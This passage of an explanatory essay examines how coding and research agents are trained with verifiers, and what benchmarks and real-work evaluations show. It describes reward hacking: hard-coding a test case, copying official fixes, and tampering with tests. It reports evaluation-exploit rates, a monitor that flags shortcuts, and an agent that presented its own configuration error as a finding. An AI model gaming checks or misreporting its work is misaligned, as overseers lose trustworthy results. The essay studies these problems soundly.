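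Coding had other advantages. Pretraining had included vast amounts of code, so models succeeded often enough to learn from practice, and the people building the agents were programmers who wanted to use them. OpenAI's releases also don't follow the predicted order exactly. The company launched its screen agent and deep research several months before Codex, and it used a model to grade deep research's answers. Easy checking probably helped coding a great deal, but developers could start training agents without it.

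*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported bug. Such tests can penalise correct solutions. Weak tests, like those in TMAX's audit, reward wrong solutions.

### Four kinds of verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, starts from the premise that checking a solution is usually easier than producing one, but that this has begun to reverse for coding agents. Models now produce complicated solutions easily, and it is harder to judge reliably whether those solutions do what the user wanted. If so, the gap between generation and verification that Swamy and colleagues used to explain reinforcement learning's advantage may be shrinking in some kinds of work.

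The team sets three requirements for a verifier. It should be scalable, meaning that it takes few enough resources to run throughout training; faithful, meaning that its verdicts reflect what the user wants; and robust, meaning that its verdicts stay accurate when a model is being optimized for a high score. Test suites are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Judging models are scalable and more faithful, but a strong model can exploit their weaknesses. Human experts are faithful and robust but far too slow.

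The team tried four verifiers on different kinds of work:

| Work | Verifier | Use in the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Test suite, with a monitor for cheating | Reinforcement learning |
| Building web pages | System that operates the page in a browser | Reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning |
| Everyday help for programmers | The user's replies | Supervised and preference training on recorded sessions |
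| Long projects from a specification | Agent that inspects the finished code | Choosing training data |

As success becomes harder to define, the experiments rely less on fresh practice and more on filtered or recorded examples. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning is a practical choice that suits some tasks better than others. But these experiments are only one team's selection, and Alibaba may have used the softer verifiers for reinforcement learning elsewhere.

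For bug fixing, the team accepts a test suite only if it fails before the human fix and passes after it. Such a suite can still be unfair. Some task descriptions referred to private Slack conversations, and some tests required the agent to reproduce a typing error. The team therefore had an agent inspect each task and judge whether the description was clear and whether the tests matched it. Measured against human labels, the best version of this agent had an F1 score of 81 for judging whether the tests matched, where 100 would mean no errors. Scores for judging clarity were above 90.

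Faulty tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved. A developer who looks only at success rates may therefore mistake a faulty task for a hard one and waste many attempts on it. Filtering out faulty tasks improved reinforcement learning results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

Web pages need a different check, because code that runs without errors can still produce an ugly page or a button that does nothing. The team first used a model that looked at the source code and screenshots and worked through a checklist averaging 26 items. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but on individual comparisons it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. This weakness matters much more in training, because reinforcement learning depends on the score of each attempt, while a ranking averages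 over hundreds of pages.

Models also learned to get higher scores from such judges by writing ever longer code. The replacement verifier plans clicks and keystrokes, carries them out in a real browser, and passes the recording to a judging model. Training with it produced better pages without the growth in code length. It also improved rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method. When the team used it to select the best of four attempts for fine-tuning, the score on its human-judged test rose from 78 to 84.

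In everyday use, the person who asked for the work knows best whether it succeeded. The team analysed about 125,500 sessions in which Alibaba's senior engineers used a coding assistant. After the opening request, 76.6% of users' messages gave no clear verdict, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users usually just ask for the next thing. Rejection fine-tuning on the few approved responses would discard most of this information. The team also trained with a method that makes rejected passages less likely. It reports that its feedback training improved scores on five internal benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 points on one.

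Long projects are the hardest case because a specification leaves so many details open that no prepared test suite can cover them. For these projects, the team's agent inspects the finished code over several rounds. Training on data the agent selected gave better results than training on the same amount of randomly chosen data. This is a much smaller claim than the ones for bug fixing. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also says that checking, more than raw ability, is often the obstacle in training long-running agents, and that reinforcement learning can stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to verify.

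### Passing without solving

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the difference between what the verifier measures and what the developer wants. Suppose a calendar function gives the wrong result in every leap year, and the only test checks 29 February 2024. An agent could pass the test by adding a special case for that date, but the function would still be wrong in 2028.

Once a model finds a trick that earns reward, such as copying the official fix for a bug from the internet, reinforcement learning makes the model use it more often. Suppose that, out of eight attempts at a task, two fix the bug, one copies the official fix and five fail. If the copied fix and the two real ones pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.375, and all three get the same advantage (reward minus average), +0.625. If the developer instead gives the copied fix a reward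 of 0, its advantage falls to −0.25 and the advantage of each real fix rises to +0.75.

The Qwen team looked for shortcuts like this in its model's training attempts. The model looked up the original solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but those passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, probably because the team had secured the environment against such changes, which was easier than preventing the model from searching for the answer.

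The team then built a monitor that reads each attempt's commands, file edits and network use, and penalises suspicious activity. A reviewing agent regularly examined new attempts for tricks that the monitor didn't yet recognise. The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. The "all passes" columns add together the flagged and unflagged successes, which the team reports separately.

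| Test | All passes: no monitor | All passes: monitor | Unflagged passes: no monitor | Unflagged passes: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor had better test results, but more than half of its successes on SWE-bench Verified involved a flagged shortcut. The same monitor penalized shortcuts during training and counted them in the final results, so a success that used a shortcut it missed would count as legitimate. The real improvement could therefore be smaller than the table shows.

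*The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking an inevitable result of continued optimisation towards an imperfect measure, but how often it happens varies widely between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results on 25 scenarios from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the evaluation in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Since all the leading developers use reinforcement learning, the differences probably come from their reward design and other training.

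A model with a low rate on such a test may still not do what its user wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user asked for. This is one person's impression, but a test for obvious cheating could miss the problem he describes.

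### A judge can choose well and train badly

Shum and colleagues found that picking the best of several attempts demands less of a verifier than reinforcement learning does. They compared two verifiers that improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick the best attempt. When the same verifiers supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

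Picking the best attempt works as long as a correct one gets the top score. For example, a judge might score eight attempts, giving 0.95 to one correct attempt, 0.40 to the only other correct one, and 0.80 to each of the six wrong ones. A developer who keeps the top attempt gets a working patch. Reinforcement learning compares each score with the average, which is about 0.77, so the second correct attempt gets an advantage of −0.37 and each wrong attempt gets a small positive one, and training would make the six wrong attempts slightly more likely.

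Shum and colleagues therefore recommend checking two further properties. A judge should score correct attempts above wrong ones across the whole range. It should also be calibrated, so that about nine in ten attempts with a score of 0.9 are correct. They trained their own judge with these properties in mind. By choosing among 32 attempts, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding it to the test-based rewards in reinforcement learning improved results by three points over tests alone. The two figures come from different set-ups, but search clearly offers substantial gains without changing the agent's weights. However, the developer has to pay for 32 attempts at every task, while training is mostly a one-time cost.

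Wu, Zhao and colleagues had the model compare pairs of its own failed attempts, with the correct patch for reference, so that GRPO can learn even from groups in which every attempt fails. The comparisons adjust each reward by up to 0.15 in either direction, so a failure never gets a reward as high as a success. Average accuracy on SWE-bench Verified rose from 32.1% to 34.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 34.4% to 35.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model, though the second gain is within the variation between evaluation runs. Such comparisons can supplement a reliable test, but these results don't show that they could replace one.

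### Longer tasks and real work

Agents practise mostly on tasks with automatic checks, which leaves open how well they do on other work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against that time. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In its first paper on the measure, in 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes.

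An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If an agent had a constant risk of failure per hour of work and a 50% horizon of eight hours, its 80% horizon would be only 2.6 hours, and its 95% horizon about 35 minutes. Someone who gave this agent a day's work could expect it to fail about half the time.

By November 2026, some forecasts based on such trends implied that in 2027 AI would complete tasks that take people years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that METR's measure is based on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real jobs. Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of its own researchers' work, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those trends predicted.

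OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the length would have cut the October rate from 46% to about 21% (0.46²). The agents did better than that on the longer tasks, probably because the tasks differ in difficulty.

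The success rates for different kinds of work only partly fit the prediction about checking. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models efficiently, although a computer can test such code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents in the same study succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, which are hard to check automatically, and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The tasks weren't equally difficult, and language models were already good at writing messages before this kind of training, but the ease of checking a type of work clearly doesn't determine how well agents do it.

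Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, but every task would still have gone back for revision.

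The models did better on well-defined coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphics. But Epoch had already removed a simpler chart task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and dropping tasks as models master them makes the average understate progress.

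The November round covered six models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's overall measure of model ability.

Agents can improve quickly at work outside software that has no automatic tests, although they started from almost nothing and their success rates are still low. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out and 15.8% by mid-2026.

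An easily measured goal isn't always enough, either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could run experiments and measure the results, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method brought, because the hard part was finding a good idea to test.

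### Why these scores don't isolate reinforcement learning

None of these measurements compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI has also published figures showing that its pretrained models have become better at predicting text, as Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*. A model that starts out knowing more will solve more tasks after the same amount of reinforcement learning, so gains from better pretraining could be mistaken for gains from better reinforcement learning.

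Longer context windows and better harnesses also improve agents' performance. An agent that can keep more of its work in view is less likely to lose an important error message, and one with better tools needs fewer steps. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index came from newer models running in stronger harnesses. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Epoch or METR would need a copy of a model saved just before that stage, and would have to test both versions with the same tools, context and budget.

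Comparing successive versions of a model can separate the effect of later training from that of pretraining. ChinaTalk says that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 share a pretrained model, so the improvement must come from later training. That training usually includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and the evidence on which matters more is mixed. ChinaTalk reports that reinforcement learning brought most of the gains on a variety of benchmarks for Mistral Large 4, while supervised fine-tuning seemed to bring more for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. One possible reason is that Chinese developers rely more on imitating stronger models, which would make the supervised stage look more powerful.

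### Learning from experience or skill by skill

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued that human data was running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that it could not contain discoveries nobody had made yet. They predicted that agents would come to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, over long, continuous periods instead of short, separate episodes. The agents' rewards would come from measurable effects of their actions instead of people's opinions of those actions.

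Part of this has happened. Developers have put much more effort into training models through practice, and GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics for which there was no demonstration to copy. The Qwen team's use of engineers' reactions also resembles what Silver and Sutton had in mind, since the signal comes from people who needed the code to work. But most agents still practise in separate episodes that a developer can reset, with tests and rubrics written by people or other models. They also start from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, and many projects still use imitation before practice.

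The opposing view is that reinforcement learning teaches one skill at a time. Rane told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some generalisation but that the method had "fundamental limitations". Kantrowitz expected different companies' models to become good at different tasks as a result, such as accounting or booking concert tickets. The trade in environments fits this view. If practice in one office program taught a model to use all the others, developers would have little reason to buy a separate environment for each.

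Later evidence falls somewhere in between. TMAX's agents kept much of their improvement in unfamiliar harnesses, and UI-TARS-2, trained mostly in browsers, also improved on desktops and phones, but these tests were fairly similar to the training tasks. On Epoch's tasks, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. This fits the skill-by-skill view, though clearly defined tasks may simply be easier.

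Imitation training can also generalise weakly. FireAct's imitation training barely carried over to questions in other formats, and in the SWE-RL experiment supervised fine-tuning harmed unrelated abilities more than reinforcement learning did. A developer who wants an agent to do accounting may therefore need to train it on accounting tasks with either method. The developer would also need a reliable way to check the accounts if using reinforcement learning, or a person or model that can already do them well if using imitation.
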